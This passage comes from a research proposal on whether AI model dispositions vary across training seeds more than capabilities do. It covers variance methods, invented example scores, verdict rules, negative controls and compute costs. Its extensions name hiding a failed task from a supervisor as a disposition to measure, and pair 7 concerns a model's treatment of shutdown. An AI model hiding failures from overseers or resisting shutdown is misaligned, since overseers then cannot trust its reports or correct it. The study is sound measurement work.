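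This assumes that runs vary equally under every recipe. If five recipes had twice the spread of the other twenty, the effective degrees of freedom would fall from 50 to about 32, and the factor would rise to 1.4. Magnusson and colleagues report standard deviations of up to 2 points of accuracy for some recipes on most tasks, which may suggest unequal variances. But a standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise. Even if all 25 recipes had the same true spread, the largest of the 25 estimates would typically be 1.9 times the true value. The group can handle both equal and unequal variances by resampling whole recipes to get its intervals.

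For a general claim about dispositions, the number of pairs matters more than the number of runs. Suppose the true ratios typically differ from their average by a factor of 1.5. With twelve pairs, we would know the average ratio to within a factor of about 1.3. Doubling the number of pairs would reduce this uncertainty to a factor of 1.2, while doubling the number of recipes would hardly change it.

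### The analysis on invented data

This table shows invented scores for pair 1, without direct training, from four of the recipes. Each cell gives the percentages for the two post-training seeds of one pretraining run.

| Recipe | Adding: run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Standing by a sum: run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29, 31 | 34, 30 | 28, 28 | 31, 25 | 32, 36 | 24, 26 |
| 2 | 34, 32 | 30, 32 | 36, 34 | 36, 34 | 34, 40 | 32, 28 |
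| 3 | 27, 27 | 27, 29 | 27, 25 | 24, 28 | 25, 23 | 30, 32 |
| 4 | 30, 32 | 35, 33 | 28, 28 | 38, 32 | 27, 31 | 33, 31 |

For addition under recipe 1, the run averages are 30, 32 and 28. Their squared deviations from the recipe's average of 30 add up to 8. The other recipes contribute 8, 2 and 18, for a total of 36. Dividing by the eight degrees of freedom gives M₁ = 4.5. The rest of the calculation, in squared percentage points, is:

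| | Adding | Standing by a sum |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of run averages, M₁ | 36/8 = 4.5 | 112/8 = 14 |
| Variance between post-training seeds, M₂ | 2 | 8 |
| Noise variance, N (assumed) | 1.5 | 2 |
| σ² = M₁ + M₂/2 − N | 4 | 16 |
| Between-run spread, σ | 2 points | 4 points |

The ratio is 2.0 in percentage points and stays 2.0 in log-odds, because the average rates are nearly equal (30.25% and 30.5%). To estimate the reference spread, the group takes the variance of the four recipe averages and subtracts M₁/3, the part that comes from having only three runs per recipe. This gives standard deviations of 2.18 points for addition and 2.24 points for standing by a sum, so the ratio of relative sensitivities is 1.9.

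With only four recipes, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to 4.0, so these data can't rule out equal sensitivity. If all 25 recipes gave the same variances, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.6.

Suppose the complete study gives these ratios for the twelve pairs: 2.0, 1.4, 1.1, 2.6, 1.7, 0.9, 1.5, 3.0, 1.2, 1.8, 1.3 and 2.2. Their logarithms average 0.486, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.63. The standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.36, so the standard error is 0.36/√12, or 0.10. The 95% t interval for the ratio, with 11 degrees of freedom, runs from 1.29 to 2.04.

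We can check this result without assuming a bell curve. If it made no difference which behavior in a pair was the disposition, each ratio would have been equally likely to come out inverted. There are 2¹², or 4,096, ways to choose which of the twelve ratios to invert, and only six of them give an average at least as far from 1 as the observed one, so the p-value is 6/4,096, or about 0.0015.

### What would count as a gap

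The group should fix the rules for its verdict before it scores any model:

| Verdict | 95% interval for the average ratio |
|---|---|
| Real gap | entirely on one side of 1, and reaching beyond 0.67 or 1.5 |
| No important gap | entirely between 0.67 and 1.5 |
| Undecided | anything else |

Either of the first two verdicts must hold on all three scales, or the result is undecided. The invented interval of 1.29 to 2.04 would indicate a real gap if the same verdict held on the other two scales.

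The limits of 0.67 and 1.5 form an equivalence margin, a range within which a difference is too small to matter. The number of runs needed to estimate an average grows with the square of the spread, so at a ratio of 1.5, a developer needs 2.25 times as many runs for a disposition as for a capability. Below that ratio, few developers would plan their tests differently. Someone who disagrees can choose another margin if they do so in advance.

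A margin also has to be wider than the study's uncertainty. If that uncertainty is a factor of 1.3, a true ratio of 2 would typically give an interval of 1.5 to 2.6, and a true ratio of 1 would give 0.76 to 1.3. The study could therefore support either conclusion, though at a true ratio of 1.3 the result would usually be inconclusive.

Chang and colleagues set a limit that was too tight. To check their post-training, they applied it to a model that another institute had already post-trained in the same way, and compared refusal rates with the institute's version on seven sets of prompts. They had decided in advance to stop if any rate differed by more than 3 points. One differed by 5.2 points, but two of their own post-training seeds differed by 5.6 points on the same prompts, so a difference of that size was ordinary variation. They continued and reported that they had broken their own rule.

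### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the right answer is no difference. In the first control, the group takes one model per recipe, collects six fresh sets of responses from it, and analyzes them as if they came from that recipe's six models. For each behavior, the estimated between-run variance should be within about 0.5 squared points of zero. If many behaviors fall outside that range, the noise correction is wrong. The group should keep any negative estimates.

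In the second control, the group compares capabilities with each other. Twelve capabilities form 66 pairs. If the larger spread in a pair is typically 1.6 times the smaller, then a ratio of 1.6 between one disposition and one capability is unremarkable, and only a consistent direction across many disposition-capability pairs can support the claim.

Without matching, even two capabilities can seem to differ greatly in sensitivity. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds. The standard deviation of the models' scores averaged 2.15 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and 0.21 points on HellaSwag. COPA has 100 questions and HellaSwag has 10,042. Sampling noise alone could explain the whole spread on COPA, so the tenfold difference doesn't show which skill is more sensitive.

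The group should have people label about 200 responses for each of the ten behaviors in the five judged pairs, capabilities included, to check the judge's accuracy. When Chang and colleagues audited their judge on jailbreak prompts, it caught 97.7% of the responses that people counted as failures to refuse, but it also flagged about 37% of the others. Youden's J, the factor by which a judge shrinks true differences (see "Scoring both at the same level of detail"), is then 0.977 + 0.63 − 1, or about 0.61. Such a judge would make the spread in refusal appear about 40% smaller than it is.

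### Two further training changes

The core study varies the seed. A second arm varies the subset of post-training data, using the three pretrained models of one recipe. The group sets aside a tenth of the examples in each category as a reserve. For each run, it replaces a random tenth of the remaining examples with reserve examples from the same category and leaves everything else in place. Eight subsets for each of the three models give 24 runs and 21 degrees of freedom, enough to estimate a ratio to within a factor of about 1.55.

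The group has to change both stages of post-training together, because an example it removes from the first stage could otherwise return in the second. At least 14,534 of the 378,301 response pairs in the second stage reuse a safety prompt from the first stage word for word.

In a third arm, the group takes one assistant per recipe and fine-tunes a separate copy on each of the six behaviors in pairs 1, 3 and 8. Each dataset has 500 examples, and the datasets are similar in total length. The group trains a seventh copy on the assistant's own answers to ordinary questions, as a baseline. After subtracting the change in the baseline, the group compares how much each dataset shifted the behavior it targeted and how much it shifted the other behavior in the pair. It should compare copies that have completed the same fraction of their learning, for the reasons in "Applying the same training changes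 to both."

### What it would cost

An H200-hour is one hour of work by one H200, a chip widely used for AI. Chang and colleagues used about 745 H200-hours for each pretraining run that they repeated, 29.9 for post-training one assistant, and 1.87 for generating and judging 124,520 responses from it. At that rate, generating and judging 24,000 responses takes 0.36 H200-hours. The short fine-tunes need minutes of computing, and the estimate is 0.1 H200-hours for each, including loading and saving.

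| Part of the study | H200-hours |
|---|---|
| 300 short fine-tunes on datasets A and B | 30 |
| Scoring those models at temperatures of 1 and 0 | 216 |
| Data-subset arm | 740 |
| Small-fine-tune arm | 80 |
| Repeated scoring for the first negative control | 54 |
| Pilots and failed jobs (a guess) | 200 |
| Total | about 1,300 |

A machine with eight of these chips would finish in about a week. At an assumed price of $3 per H200-hour, the computing would cost roughly $3,900, more than half of it for the data-subset arm. Writing 24,000 distinct test prompts and labeling 2,000 responses would probably take the group longer than the computing. Public models make the study affordable, since repeating the 75 pretraining runs would take about 56,000 H200-hours.

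### Limits of the design

Models with 1 billion parameters have simple dispositions. One of them may pick the option that lets an operator switch it off even if it has no representation of being switched off, so pair 7 is weak evidence about how a frontier model would treat shutdown. All 75 pretrained models also share one design and one ratio of training text to parameters.

Chang and colleagues trained the assistants without reinforcement learning (RL), stopping before the two RL stages of the procedure they followed. Much of the informal testimony about shifting personalities concerns RL, so even a clear finding of no important gap would leave that testimony untested.

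The result also applies only to one post-training recipe. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data for one data recipe, the share of jailbreaks that the model was judged to have failed to refuse fell from 49% to 25%. Refusals across prompts were less correlated between two assistants with the same pretraining run but different safety data (0.56) than between two with different pretraining runs but the same safety data (0.81). The ratio of spreads may also depend on such post-training choices.

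### Extensions

*PolyPythias* would show whether the ratio changes with size. It has ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and 154 saved checkpoints per run. Ten runs are enough to estimate the ratio to within a factor of about 2.0 at each size, or about 1.35 for all five sizes combined if the ratio is the same at each. The models haven't had post-training, so the group would have to add it or use tests that suit plain text predictors. The group would also need to test easy capabilities, because all five sizes score no better than chance on several standard tests. Two of the ten largest models had sudden jumps in training loss and unusually low accuracy, so the group should report results with and without them.

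The project's own tests measured gender bias as well as accuracy. The bias scores varied a lot between seeds, but *PolyPythias* suggests this reflects unreliable tests more than real differences in bias. Applying the noise correction could test part of that explanation without new training.

Another option is to post-train the 20 models that Heineman and colleagues released, ten of which differ in data order and ten in initial parameters. This would take about 600 H200-hours and show whether data order and initial parameters affect dispositions and capabilities differently.

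The ten larger models from Madaan and colleagues would allow a valuable test at 7 billion parameters. Training each one took 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds on 256 A100s, an older type of chip, or about 15,000 A100-hours. Ten runs would again give a factor of about 2.0. The saved checkpoints aren't public, so an outside group would need about 150,000 A100-hours to train replacements. Meta, where three of the eight authors worked, could post-train and test the originals with a small fraction of that compute.

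A large developer could fill the most important gap by repeating the RL stage of a real assistant with ten or twenty seeds from one saved checkpoint, then scoring every run on matched pairs. Twenty runs would be enough to estimate each ratio to within a factor of 1.6. The developer could include dispositions that small models can't show, such as hiding a failed task from a supervisor during a long piece of work, and pair them with skills of similar length and difficulty. It wouldn't have to release any models, because outsiders could calculate the ratios from a table of base rates, between-run spreads and noise variances for each behavior.
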